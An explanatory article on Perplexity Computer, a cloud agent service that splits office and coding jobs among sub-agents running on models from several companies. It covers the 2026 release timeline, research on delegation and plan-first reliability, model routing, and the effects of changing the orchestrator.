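# Perplexity Computer: an AI agent that divides work among many models

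## What Perplexity Computer is and how it was launched

Perplexity Computer is a software service that carries out office and programming jobs by dividing them among AI models from several companies. The San Francisco firm Perplexity launched it on 25 February 2026 under the name "Computer". Users describe the result they want, such as a website, a report or a dataset, and the service plans the work, does it on remote servers and returns finished files. *Perplexity launches 'Computer' super agent* (Jones, 2026) reports the company's statement that Computer can run by itself for hours or even months. In the launch announcement, quoted by VentureBeat, chief executive Aravind Srinivas wrote that the company had been working on the product for the past two months, so there had been little time to observe a job running for months.

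Perplexity Computer was first available only to subscribers to Perplexity Max, the company's most expensive plan for individuals, at $200 a month. Perplexity promised access within weeks to businesses on Enterprise plans and to subscribers to the Pro plan, which 9to5Mac lists at $20 a month. Perplexity charges for Computer tasks in credits, and the Max plan included 10,000 a month, according to The Next Web's *Perplexity turns your Mac mini into a 24/7 AI agent* (2026).

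Until then, Perplexity's main product had been an "answer engine", a rival to Google Search that answers questions with a short text and cited sources, as Goldman wrote in *After months of quiet, Perplexity's CEO steps into the OpenClaw moment* (2026). The company had also built Comet, a web browser with a built-in AI assistant, and Techzine traces Computer back to that work.

### From a language model to an orchestrator

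Suppose a marketing manager wants five competitors' prices looked up, put in a slide deck, and emailed to the team. Perplexity uses nearly the same example on its help page *What is Computer?*, and it is simple enough to show what each part of the system does.

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of writing to take in text and produce the text likely to follow it. If the manager types the request into a language model without any tools, it returns only text. That text may include a plausible table of prices, but the prices come from the training data and may be a year old or wrong. The model by itself cannot open the competitors' websites, make a slide file or send an email.

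Tool calls make up for part of this. Along with the manager's request, the developers give the model a list of functions, one of which might fetch a web page. To use it, the model outputs the function's name and the page's address in a fixed format. Ordinary software outside the model recognises the format, fetches the page and adds its contents to the model's input. The model's next output can draw on the competitor's current price list.

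An agent is a language model that runs in a loop of such calls. Each result goes back into the model, which produces the next call, until the job is done or the software reaches a limit. In the example, an agent might fetch the first competitor's home page, follow a link to the pricing page, write the figures into a file and go on to the second competitor. Engineers call everything around the model the harness: the standing instructions, the tools, the memory and the rules for running the loop. Computer uses Perplexity's own harness with models that mostly belong to other companies.

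Computer splits the manager's job among several agents instead of having one agent do every step in turn. One model, the orchestrator, plans the work and starts sub-agents, each with a narrower task. Five sub-agents could look up the five competitors at the same time, and another could turn the resulting table into slides. The orchestrator gathers the results and sends the deck through a connector, a link to an outside service, in this case the manager's Gmail account. According to Techzine, the sub-agents need not wait for one another, so one can draft a document while another is still collecting the data for it, and Computer can start new ones when it runs into a problem.

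The sub-agents can also run on different models. At launch the orchestrator was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and Perplexity counted 19 models in the whole system, including models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. The software normally chooses which model handles each part of a task, a process known as routing, but users could assign a subtask to a particular model themselves. Perplexity calls the design model-agnostic, meaning that it can replace one company's model with another's. Srinivas told Goldman that the orchestration is the product and the model is a tool.

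### How Computer differs from Search, and from a computer

Perplexity still offers its older product, Search, alongside Computer. If the manager had asked Search what a competitor charges, it would have returned a paragraph with links, and the manager would still have had to make the slides and write the email. On its help page, Perplexity summarizes the difference as "Perplexity answers your questions. Computer does your work." The two are also billed differently, since ordinary searches use no credits.

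Search and Computer overlap more than the slogan suggests. Within about a month of Computer's launch, Search's research modes could also produce presentations, spreadsheets and websites, according to the company's 27 March update in Releasebot's *Perplexity Release Notes* (2026), an aggregator's copy of the company's announcements. A clearer difference is that Computer can send emails, change records in a connected account, and repeat tasks on a schedule, such as checking a price every Monday.

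Computer is software, not a device, though its name has caused some confusion. For each task, Perplexity starts a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine with its own file system and browser, where the agents work. heise online's *Perplexity builds "Personal Computer" based on Mac mini* describes this as a dedicated computer instance in Perplexity's data centre. The user's laptop only sends the request and can be shut while the work continues. Perplexity later added Personal Computer and Portable Computer, which are also software but run partly or wholly on a machine the customer already owns.

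### OpenClaw, Claude Cowork and the timing of the launch

Perplexity launched Computer when the industry was talking mainly about agents and the company seemed to have no part in the conversation. Srinivas, who normally posts often on social media, had been quiet for weeks, and Goldman writes that some observers had begun to wonder whether the company had lost its way. Two other products had shaped what people expected of an agent that winter.

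One was OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger. It first appeared in November 2025 and had several names, including Clawdbot and Moltbot, before becoming very popular in early 2026. Users install it on their own computer and send it instructions through a chat app such as WhatsApp or Telegram. It can access the files, email and accounts on that computer. Many people bought a separate computer to run it, usually Apple's Mac mini, and heise online mentions reports that the Mac mini temporarily sold out in places. OpenAI hired Steinberger shortly before Computer's launch.

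Goldman described Computer as "an OpenClaw for everyone else". OpenClaw takes some skill to set up. Users have to type commands in a terminal and enter API keys, which are passwords that let a program use a company's model at the user's expense. Srinivas told Goldman that Perplexity's own engineers took a long time to get it running.

The other product was Claude Cowork, which Anthropic had released in January. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent*, reported that it could read, change and create files on a user's computer, and that Anthropic offered it as a preview to subscribers paying $100 or $200 a month. (Anthropic's plan is also called Max but is unrelated to Perplexity's.) Cowork grew out of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, and offered the same abilities in an ordinary app window. The user picks a folder, and the agent works on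 its contents inside a virtual machine on the user's Mac, according to AI Central's *Cowork*. Anthropic's *Cowork, a research preview* states that the first version ran only on Macs and did not sync to the web or a phone.

To make the price comparison with OpenClaw, the manager would have set up a machine, connected a model of their choice and paid that model's maker for its use. Cowork would have used only a Claude model and saved the slides in a folder on the manager's Mac. Both agents act on the user's machine, although their models usually run on the makers' servers. Computer kept the agent, the files and the browser in the cloud, and its subscription covered models from several competing companies.

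The Verge, as quoted by VentureBeat, described Computer as "somewhere between OpenClaw and Claude Cowork". That may be fair in terms of how much freedom the agent has and how hard it is to use. But Computer differed from both in where the work happens, and Perplexity made this a selling point. Srinivas compared OpenClaw's broad access to a local machine with malware.

At its first developer conference on 11 March, two weeks after the launch, Perplexity announced Personal Computer, a program that runs around the clock on the user's own Mac mini and connects the files and applications there to Computer. Its safeguards include a requirement that the user approve sensitive actions, a record of every session and a switch to stop the agent. Despite these safeguards, heise online likened the program to OpenClaw. When the program became available to more users in May, it still sent demanding tasks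 to Perplexity's servers, according to MacRumors' *Perplexity's New Mac App Brings Personal Computer to Pro Users* (2026).

### Releases from February to November 2026

Pro subscribers got access to Computer on 13 March, a little over two weeks after the launch, as Perplexity had promised. This access was less useful than it sounds because the monthly credits still came only with Max. Paying Pro subscribers did not get a weekly allowance of Computer use with their plan until 9 November, according to *Perplexity Computer, Going Into 2027* (Karo, 2026), a review by a newsletter writer who had used the product almost daily since launch night. By then Perplexity was also letting some people in the United States try Computer on the web for free.

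Many later releases moved work onto the customer's own hardware or gave the agent longer-lasting duties. Portable Computer can keep the model, the files and the work on a machine with Nvidia chips, and local work uses no credits (Nuñez, 2026, *Perplexity partners with Nvidia to launch Portable Computer*). Teammates, the most prominent addition of the autumn, are agents that hold a standing role, such as watching bug reports or following a market. Perplexity released them as a research preview that excluded Pro subscribers (Sugue, 2026, *Perplexity launches Teammates AI agents for Max users*).

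Some of the dates are approximate. Karo dates the Mac version to 16 April, while the company's release notes are dated 17 April. Releasebot lists the Windows version under 26 April, but it first recorded the entry on 5 August, and the entry mentions Brain, a memory feature that Perplexity introduced in July, so a summer release is much more likely.

| Date in 2026 | Release or change | Source |
|---|---|---|
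| 25 February | Launch for Max subscribers, with 19 models | VentureBeat |
| 11 March | Enterprise version; announcement of Personal Computer | The Next Web |
| 13 March | Access for all Pro subscribers | Releasebot |
| 16 April | Personal Computer for the Mac, at first for Max subscribers | Karo |
| 4 May | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as default orchestrator; plans shown for approval before long tasks | Releasebot |
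| 7 May | Mac version for Pro and Enterprise | MacRumors |
| 29 May | Computer inside Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and Teams | Releasebot |
| 13 July | Brain, a memory that carries over from task to task | Releasebot |
| 15 July | New sandbox, SPACE, for all sessions | Karo |
| By 5 August | Personal Computer for Windows | Releasebot |
| 25 August | Portable Computer, on the user's own Nvidia hardware | Nuñez |
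| 17 September | Effort settings, from Light to Ultra | Karo |
| 21 September | Trial use for some non-paying accounts in the US | Releasebot |
| 5 October | Automations, which start on a schedule or after an event | Releasebot |
| 20 October | Fully local mode on the Mac | Karo |
| 5 November | Teammates, for Max subscribers | Karo |
| 9 November | Weekly included use for paying Pro subscribers | Karo |

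## How a request is planned and divided among sub-agents

Perplexity has explained only in outline how the orchestrator splits a request into jobs, orders them and decides which to give to sub-agents. According to Techzine's account of the launch material, Computer breaks a request into tasks and subtasks, and its sub-agents handle web research, drafting, data processing and calls to connected services.

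Most of the finer detail comes from people outside Perplexity. The fullest account is an independent guide titled *Perplexity Computer*. It labels many points "confirmed", but several of them rest on a technical teardown by Ajit Singh, who is also outside the company and worked from the product's standing instructions and tool calls. Singh's findings are specific and plausible, but they describe the product as it was soon after launch.

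### One run, step by step

In its coverage of the launch, VentureBeat gave the example of a request for a week in Japan, with flights under $1,200 and a full itinerary that includes restaurant reservations. The article does not list the subtasks, so the hypothetical split below shows how an orchestrator might divide the work.

| | Subtask | What it has to wait for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Settle the departure city, dates and number of travellers | The user's answers, if the orchestrator asks |
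| 2 | Find flights under $1,200 | 1 |
| 3 | List sights that suit the season | 1 |
| 4 | Look up train times between the likely cities | Nothing |
| 5 | List restaurants and how to book them | 1 |
| 6 | Choose the route and give each day a place | 2, 3 and 4 |
| 7 | Reserve tables | 5, 6 and the user's approval |
| 8 | Check everything and write the itinerary | All of the above |

The request sets a length and a price limit but leaves out the departure city, the dates and the number of travellers. The orchestrator can ask for these or assume them. Singh's teardown lists a tool that asks the user a question and pauses the work until they answer.

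Once the dates are settled, four sub-agents can work on the flights, sights, trains and restaurants at the same time. The route has to wait for the flight, which determines where and when the travellers land. The reservations have to wait for the route, because a table in Kyoto on Thursday is only useful if the travellers are there that day.

*AdaptOrch* (2026), a paper on fitting the arrangement of agents to the task, expresses the difference in two formulas. The output of a subtask that can run immediately is A(d, c), where A is the agent, d is the description of the subtask and c is the background that all the agents share. The output of a subtask that has to wait is A(d, c, r), where r is the results of every earlier subtask it depends on, shortened if they are too long for the model. In the Japan example, the restaurant search needs only d and c, but the choice of route also needs the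 flight, the sights and the train times.

Parallel work saves time only on the parts that do not depend on each other. If the four lookups took 6, 8, 3 and 5 minutes, one agent would need 22 minutes to do them in turn, while four sub-agents would finish in 8, the length of the longest lookup. Subtasks 6, 7 and 8 would take as long as before.

The orchestrator then has to reconcile the sub-agents' results. *AdaptOrch* describes a lead agent that keeps the task list, tracks the other agents' progress and resolves conflicts between their results. For example, one agent might choose a cheap flight that lands in Osaka at ten in the evening when another has planned dinner in Tokyo that night. Perplexity's help page mentions "coordination agents" that manage handoffs between specialists, but it does not explain how they check the specialists' work. Since March, enterprise customers have also had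 Final Pass, a separate review step that, according to Releasebot, checks finished documents for contradictions and factual errors.

Perplexity and Singh also name different kinds of sub-agent. The company's help page lists market research, financial analysis and news monitoring, while Singh found types for research, coding, website building, document and media creation, and general work. The lists may differ because Perplexity's describes uses and Singh's describes the underlying software.

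### What the orchestrator hands over and gets back

According to Singh, the orchestrator starts a sub-agent through a tool call with two main parts, a task and some context. The sub-agent gets no other information about the job. For the flights, the task might be to find return fares from Chicago to Tokyo or Osaka in the first half of April, and the context might be that there are two travellers with a suitcase each. The sub-agent writes its findings to a file in a shared workspace, and the orchestrator reads the file.

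Other agent systems work in a similar way. In the personal agent that *SemaClaw* (2026) presents, the orchestrator describes the subtask in ordinary language and receives only the result, not the intermediate steps. This keeps the orchestrator's context small. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and its output tends to get worse as irrelevant text builds up there. If a single agent handled a whole trip in one conversation, the flight search might add dozens of web pages to its context, and they could still be there when it chose restaurants.

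How much background to give a sub-agent is a matter of judgement. *AOrchestra* (2026) compared three policies on 50 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants. Sub-agents received only their instruction, everything the orchestrator had seen, or only the context it selected for them. The third policy scored highest. Sub-agents without context lacked details from earlier steps, and those with all of it had to deal with much irrelevant material. Fifty questions is a small sample, but the explanation fits what is known about long contexts.

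An orchestrator can leave out details that a sub-agent needs. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can build AI agents, measured how often this happens. Its orchestrator delegates coding through two free-text fields, task and context, the same two that Singh reports for Computer. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), the orchestrator had a detail that the sub-agent needed but did not pass it on. Most of these cases were in compliance review, where the affected builds scored 0.18 on average and the rest 0.44. The true rate is probably higher, because the researchers blamed the sub-agent when a detail arrived after it had written the code. Harder jobs may account for part of the gap in scores, since they have more details to leave out.

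Orchestrators also send information to the wrong sub-agents. *PerspectiveGap* (2026) had 27 models write instructions for teams of sub-agents. In one scenario with two similar handoff notes, the models gave each note to an agent that should not have had it, one 23.7% of the time and the other 26.6%. In other cases they left out background that an agent needed, though the instructions still looked tidy.

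This second kind of mistake is hard for a user to notice. Suppose the user mentions early in the conversation that one of the travellers cannot eat shellfish. If the orchestrator leaves this out of the restaurant brief, the sub-agent will return a complete and well-sourced list that includes several seafood places.

### When a subtask fails

When Computer runs into a problem, it starts extra sub-agents that can find API keys, research missing information or write code, according to a summary of Perplexity's launch post in the guide *Perplexity Computer*. It asks the user for help only if it is truly stuck. If the flight search found nothing under $1,200, the orchestrator might start one sub-agent to try nearby airports and another to shift the dates by a few days. If both failed, it would have to ask whether the user preferred a higher limit or a different month.

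Singh found that the hierarchy had only two levels, so a sub-agent could not start helpers of its own. A stuck flight agent would have to report back to the orchestrator, which would start the replacements. These also begin with an empty context, so they may repeat the same searches at the user's expense unless the orchestrator passes on what the first agent tried.

A whole job may no longer be limited to two levels. According to Releasebot, a Computer session has been able since 27 July to open and coordinate other sessions, for example one for each of a team's engineering tickets. If each of those sessions can start its own sub-agents, the job in effect has three levels.

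A wrong result that looks right is harder to deal with than an outright failure. The flight agent might return a fare of $1,150 that covers only one direction, and the orchestrator would receive no error to respond to. Stating in the handover what counts as finished can partly address this. In *MechMath Agent Team* (2026), a system for mathematical research, sub-agents exchange structured files that contain both data and acceptance criteria. For the flights, the criteria could require a total price that includes taxes and both directions, plus a link to the offer. Handovers in that system go only one way, which prevents two agents from arguing endlessly but also prevents a sub-agent from asking about an unclear brief.

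### Controls added after launch

At launch, Perplexity presented Computer as an agent that users could leave to work on its own. Over the following months, the company added more ways for users to intervene, according to Releasebot.

From 17 April, users could stop a single sub-agent or type an instruction to it while it worked, without restarting the job. A user who saw the restaurant agent looking only at expensive places could correct it and leave the flight search running.

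Perplexity added plan previews on 4 May. Before a long task or one that would use many credits, Computer drafts a plan and waits for the user to approve it, narrow it or ask for changes before starting any sub-agents. The release note gives no threshold for "long". By 19 June, users could also choose a Plan Mode from a menu, and Computer's clarifying questions and approval requests appeared in the box where the user types.

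Perplexity later added features for sending messages during a run. A side chat, introduced on 21 September, answers questions about the task from a snapshot of its context but cannot change the task. Since 6 November, users have also been able to hold new messages until Computer finishes its current turn. A user planning the trip to Japan could hold a request for a packing list this way, but should send "make it May instead" immediately.

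### Whether it helps to show users a plan

A preview lets the user correct a mistake before the work starts, but only if the user notices it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied this with 248 people and six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying by credit card, in a simulated environment. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out, and the researchers varied how much people took part in each stage.

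Taking part could help, because people repaired imperfect plans and corrected errors during execution, but it did not teach them when to trust the result. The researchers suggest that a plausible plan can mislead people into trusting an agent that is wrong. Taking part also took a lot of mental effort and made people less confident in their decisions, and in some tasks they made the plan worse. The study appeared in April 2025, so its agent was weaker at planning than current models, but there is no obvious reason why people would have become better at spotting a convincing mistake.

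Microsoft researchers tested a plan mode closer to Computer's in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026). Each of the 24 participants did two similar spreadsheet tasks, one with an agent that planned first and one with an agent that started work immediately. Both agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some participants built a budget and a schedule, while others picked a holiday and a film from large tables of data.

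| Average per task | Plan first | Start immediately |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10.4 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Turns in the conversation | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| Turns spent refining the spreadsheet | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Tokens the model produced (approximate) | 11,000 | 17,000 |

The finished spreadsheets had similar contents, and people were about equally satisfied with them (22 of 24 with the plan and 23 without). Most still preferred working with the plan, particularly when they were creating something new. Those who gave detailed instructions at the start tended to prefer the agent that began at once.

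The agent's clarifying questions seem to have mattered more than the plan. Participants answered 88 of the 99 questions, and those answers supplied 44% of all the requirements they stated in plan mode. Only 10 of the 24 participants changed the first plan, and only two edited it directly in the planning pane, although 14 praised the option to do so. Kumar and colleagues were testing a prototype of their own company's product on a small group, and they gave a longer tutorial for the plan mode, which may have affected people's opinions of it. The drop of about a third in tokens is still relevant to a service that bills by use, since a few questions at the start may cost less than redoing the work.

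### Where planning breaks

Some failures begin with an ambiguous request, which the orchestrator can misinterpret and then carry out without error. In the Japan example, the $1,200 could be the limit for each traveller or for the whole party. The week might or might not include the two days of travel, and "reservations" might mean booked tables or just suggestions.

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) measured how much such ambiguity matters. They used OSWorld, a benchmark in which an agent operates a desktop computer by clicking and typing, and ran each task several times. They then rewrote the instructions to make the criteria for success explicit. In another test, when the agent failed, a simulated user told it what it had misunderstood, and the agent could retry up to five times.

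| Tasks solved in all three runs | Original wording | Clarified wording | Feedback and retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.4% | 57.6% | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.3% | 70.6% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 35.7% | 38.2% | 63.4% |

Retries alone do not explain the last column. When the agent learned only that it had failed, not why, the figures were 55.7%, 66.8% and 49.6%. For GPT-5 and Claude, one attempt with clear instructions did slightly better. A real user probably could not produce gains this large, because the researchers took the clarifications from the script that marked the answers, and the simulated user also had access to the marking. A real traveller often does not know in advance which detail will matter.

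Long jobs are also fragile because small errors add up. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of the field, lists this as a main limit on agents. If a job has 20 steps and each independently succeeds 98% of the time, the whole job succeeds about 67% of the time (0.98^20). At 95% per step, it succeeds only about 36% of the time. Real runs are less simple, since agents can notice and repair errors, and many errors are harmless. But one wrong fact can also spread. For example, most flights from the United States to Japan land on the next calendar day. If the orchestrator plans the first day in Tokyo for the date of departure, several sub-agents will work from that wrong date, and every later reservation will be a day early.

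Xu recommends separating planning from execution. One part of the system proposes a plan with explicit limits and success criteria, and another carries it out with narrower permissions and human approval for the most important steps. Microsoft's team adopted a similar split after early experiments in which a single agent with both sets of instructions sometimes tried to edit the spreadsheet when it was supposed to be planning.

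Finally, the same prompt can lead to different plans on different days. A language model normally picks each word partly at random, and an early difference can change the rest of the job. In the tests by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, an agent running on GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts but only about 36% in all ten. On roughly four tasks in ten, it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. Most benchmark scores don't show this variation because they come from a single run or an average.

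To measure it, the researchers used a formula for the chance that k runs of a task all succeed. If the agent succeeded in c of n runs, the chance is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If an agent succeeded in 8 of 10 runs, the chance that three runs picked at random from those 10 all succeeded is only 56/120, or 47%.

The figures do not apply directly to Computer, which has newer models and can often use a search tool or a connector where the tested agents had to click through a screen. But they suggest that one good result is weak evidence that a task will work every time it runs.

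Fixing the plan in advance only partly improved reliability. On three smaller models, the researchers removed the randomness in word choice and reused one plan for every run. Compared with ordinary runs, the share of tasks solved in all three attempts rose from 12.5% to 18.8% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 16.9% for UI-TARS, and stayed at about 22% for Qwen. Plans drawn from the successes and failures of earlier runs helped GPT-5 more, raising it from 57.6% to 65.1% after two rounds, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 67.3% to 66.2%. Even when the plan is sound, a change in the surroundings can reduce reliability. Claude's share of tasks solved every time fell from 61.2% to 55.7% after purely cosmetic changes to the desktop.

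## Which models do the work, and how they are chosen

Once the orchestrator has split a job into parts, each part needs a model. For the trip to Japan, one model might search for flights, another might write up the itinerary, and an image model might draw a map for the cover. The choice of models affects the job's cost, speed and quality.

### The models at launch

Launch coverage names only six of Computer's original 19 models. VentureBeat gives their jobs as follows.

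| Job | Model | Maker |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestration | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic |
| Coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic |
| Deep research | Gemini | Google |
| Images | Nano Banana | Google |
| Video | Veo 3.1 | Google |
| Quick, light tasks | Grok | xAI |
| Recall from long texts, and wide web searches | GPT-5.2 | OpenAI |

According to Techzine, Gemini also created sub-agents. This seems to conflict with Singh's finding that only the orchestrator could start them, unless the research ran its own agents inside what looked like a single step.

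The other 13 are harder to identify. Some were probably Chinese open-source models, which VentureBeat mentions but does not name. Claude Sonnet 4.6 may also have been one of the 13, since Perplexity listed it as a possible orchestrator in April without announcing it as new. GPT-5.3-Codex, which writes and debugs software, and GPT-5.4 were not among the original 19, because Perplexity added both on 6 March.

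The list of models has kept changing. VentureBeat cites Perplexity's figure of one new leading model every 17.5 days on average in 2025. By 13 March Perplexity put the number of models in Computer at "20+", and it repeated that figure in April. It has since announced at least a dozen more models for Computer, but Releasebot's copy of the release notes gives no newer total. The notes list models added but not models removed, so "more than 20" is the best available figure for December 2026.

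### Open-weight models on American servers

Some of Computer's models are open-weight, meaning their developers have published the parameters, the numbers learned in training. Anyone with suitable hardware can run such a model without sending text to its developer. Perplexity can therefore run these models on servers it controls instead of paying the developers for each token.

At the launch briefing, executives told VentureBeat and other reporters that Perplexity ran the Chinese models it used entirely from its own data centres in the United States. The company had also post-trained them, or trained the finished models further, to make them more accurate and to remove what the executives called "state-infused propaganda". Perplexity published its method for removing this material, and it wrote its own low-level code to run the models efficiently.

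The main attraction seems to be price. *Perplexity's new Computer is another bet that users need many AI models*, a TechCrunch article from 27 February, reports that Perplexity used its modified Chinese models to answer queries more cheaply. Critics had attacked the company the year before for hiding this from customers. The article also says Perplexity has no expensive infrastructure projects on its books, so "its own data centres" may mean rented space and machines.

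Users can now select some of these models by name. By 5 August, Pro and Max subscribers could choose Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and DeepSeek V4 Pro followed on 24 August. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and can take in a million tokens at once, or roughly 750,000 words. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, so it costs less to run than its size suggests.

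Perplexity hosts Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in the United States, so a customer's text goes to servers there, but hosting does not change what a model learned in training. The release notes on the two models mention the servers but no post-training, so the treatment the executives described in February may not apply to them.

Open weights also let Computer pass the confidential parts of a job to a smaller model on the user's own Mac. *Your files stay put* (Nuñez, 2026) reported this feature in September.

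### Ways of routing a task

The simplest way to choose a model is a fixed rule that assigns a model to each kind of job. StrongDM, a software company, publishes its default model for each kind of work in its *Weather Report* (2026). On 4 June its engineers moved security review and several other jobs to GPT-5.5. They also stopped using Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest setting for some operations and testing work, because GPT-5.5 at its default setting was good enough.

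A rule can also choose a model by the difficulty of the task. In Opal, Optimizely's AI assistant, the user chooses a level of effort but not the model. The help page *Inference level* lists one Claude model and one Google model for each level. Quick uses the small Claude Haiku 4.5, while Standard, Balanced and Complex all use Claude Sonnet 4.6, with more reasoning at each higher level.

Fixed rules take little compute, and anyone can look up why a job went to a particular model. But each job first has to be put in the right category, and a request such as "Check this contract against last year's" could count as summarizing, legal review or file handling.

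A classifier can do the sorting. It is a small model trained on past jobs and on records of how well various models did on them. It estimates each model's chance of succeeding at a new request, and ordinary software weighs that chance against the model's price. If a model costs c and succeeds with probability p, and a failure causes the user lost time or damage worth L, the expected cost of using the model is c + (1 − p) × L.

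In an invented example, a small model costs $0.05 per task and succeeds 90% of the time, while a large one costs $0.60 and succeeds 95% of the time. If redoing a failed draft takes $2 worth of someone's time, the expected cost is $0.25 with the small model and $0.70 with the large one. For a contract check in which a mistake costs $50, the expected costs are $5.05 and $3.10, so the large model is the better buy. But the cost of a failure depends on what the user plans to do with the result, which often can't be inferred from the request. The classifier also needs new examples whenever a new model arrives.

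Alternatively, a language model can do the routing. Its input includes the subtask and short descriptions of the available models, and its output names one of them. This method handles unusual requests better and can take the whole job into account, but it costs more, and the same subtask may go to different models on different days. The descriptions are very important because a model's training data ends before newer models appear. Claude Opus 4.6's training data, for example, could not have covered the strengths of Grok 4.6, which Perplexity added in August.

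Products can combine these methods. On Replit, a service for building software with an agent, the user picks a primary model, but a higher effort setting also brings in the company's most capable models.

### What is known of Perplexity's routing

Computer appears to choose models partly by fixed defaults and partly by letting an orchestrator model decide. According to AI World's *Perplexity's return and the rise of Model Orchestration* (2026), at launch Claude Opus chose the model for each subtask. Perplexity's July note on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, then a new option for orchestrator, also lists routing among the orchestrator's duties.

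Perplexity sets the defaults. Since 4 May, OpenAI's GPT Image 2 has been the standard model for making and editing images. On 24 August, Perplexity made OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra the default for sub-agents and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna the main model for scheduled tasks. The release notes do not cover when the orchestrator chooses a model other than the default, or whether a trained classifier is involved.

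These defaults make the mix narrower than the number of models suggests. As of August, the latest default orchestrator Perplexity had announced was OpenAI's GPT-5.5. An ordinary research job could therefore run on OpenAI's models alone, from planning to image generation, unless the orchestrator or the user chose otherwise.

Price is one reason for Perplexity not to send every subtask to the strongest model. In its August notes, the company reported that Grok 4.6 had matched Claude Fable 5's score of 0.496 on the WANDR benchmark, at $7.58 per task compared with $20.30 for Claude Fable 5.

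The choice of model can depend on the user's account as well as the model's ability. Perplexity made GPT-6 Astra available for Computer tasks in September, but only to accounts with a suitable plan and data-retention terms. Two people who type the same request may therefore get different models.

### Overriding the choice

Users can assign a subtask to a particular model in the request itself, for example by asking for Grok to check competitors' price pages and Claude to write the summary. The instruction passes through the orchestrator, so it is probably less dependable than a menu setting.

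Since 17 April, users have also been able to choose the orchestrator, initially from Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Since 13 July they have been able to change it between turns of the same task, so the marketing manager could plan with an expensive model and then switch to a cheaper one for small corrections to the slides. A setting called Custom, introduced in September, fixes the model and the amount of reasoning.

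In July, Perplexity added a breakdown of usage by model, so users can see afterwards which models used the credits. The breakdown doesn't show why the orchestrator picked those models.

### Changes of orchestrator

Perplexity replaced the default orchestrator twice in the first ten weeks. Below, the launch date comes from VentureBeat, the dates for the effort levels come from Karo, and the rest come from Releasebot.

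| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 25 February | Claude Opus 4.6 is the orchestrator at launch |
| 17 April | Claude Opus 4.7 becomes the default |
| 4 May | GPT-5.5 becomes the default for Pro and Max |
| 13 July | Claude Fable 5 becomes available as an option |
| 24 August | GPT-5.6 Terra becomes available as an option |
| 17 September | Effort levels arrive, and Perplexity picks the model for each |
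| 5 October | GPT-6.1 Sol takes over the Light level |

Karo sums up the spring as "three orchestrators in 68 days". Opus 4.7 was the orchestrator for only 17 of them. The May change also moved the role from an Anthropic model to an OpenAI one, which is fair evidence that the product is model-agnostic in practice. Perplexity said it switched because GPT-5.5 made research, browsing and long jobs faster and more efficient, but its announcement included no measurements.

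As of December 2026, no single model can be identified as the default. Users who leave the choice to Perplexity now select an effort level, and the company selects the model for that level. In its release notes, Perplexity names GPT-6.1 Sol as the model for Light but does not name the models for Standard, High and Ultra. GPT-5.5 is the last model Perplexity announced as the general default, and it may well have been replaced since.

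### What to retest after a change

Karo Zieminski, who wrote the November review, had already covered the switch to GPT-5.5 in *Perplexity Computer in May 2026* (Zieminski, 2026). She pointed out that the switch put most published guides to the product out of date, and she kept Opus for hard reasoning. A reader replied that a prompt built around the quirks of Opus 4.7 can quietly stop working after such a switch, and that people who do not write software are hit hardest because they get no explanation. This is one person's comment, but it describes a weakness of any service that changes models for its customers.

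Suppose the marketing manager has had Computer prepare the price comparison every Monday since March. A new orchestrator can change the job in several ways before any sub-agent starts. It may default to monthly prices, where the old one asked whether to compare monthly or yearly. It may write shorter briefs that omit the instruction to exclude tax, or send the price lookups to a different model. A change in routing is easy to miss because the slides will look much the same.

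The manager should therefore compare the briefs, the figures and the finished deck from before and after the change. The manager should also check the number of sub-agents and the credits used, because a plan that suits one model may be wasteful with another. Saved skills, which are reusable instructions for a repeated job, need the same check as prompts.

Tasks that act on the outside world need the most care. If the only safeguard is a prompt instruction such as "ask me before you email the team", the manager should test it again with a harmless message. A connector set to "Always ask", an option Perplexity added in August, should be safer, assuming the software rather than the model enforces the pause.

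Because results vary from run to run, a short test can easily miss a new fault. If the fault appears in one run out of ten, three test runs will miss it 73% of the time (0.9^3), and it would take 29 runs to bring that chance below 5%. Few people will pay for 29 price comparisons, so it makes more sense to keep checking the real results for several weeks after a change.

Changing the model can also change the search results. In OpenAI's *Perplexity trusts GPT-6 Astra with end-to-end systems*, a customer story from September, Perplexity's co-founder Johnny Ho said that the company's search improves each time a model gets better at writing code. This happens because the model writes the programs that do the searching. OpenAI published the story to promote its own product, but a new model that writes different programs may find different pages, so a fair retest has to check the sources too.

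Choosing a fixed orchestrator avoids some of this work, but Perplexity can still change the default model for sub-agents, as it did separately in August. The model behind a name can also change. StrongDM's engineers noted in June that Google had put Gemini 3.5 Flash behind an identifier that previously referred to an older model. They welcomed this as a free upgrade, and it may have been one for their purposes, but a customer who had chosen that identifier for stability would have received a different model without changing anything.

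### Model Council

Routing gives each part of a job to one model, while Model Council puts the same question to several models at once and compares their answers. Model Council existed before Computer had its own version. Product Hunt's listing for the original feature, *Model Council in Perplexity*, describes three models answering at the same time, with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus as examples, and a "synthesizer" that merges the answers and marks where they agree and conflict.

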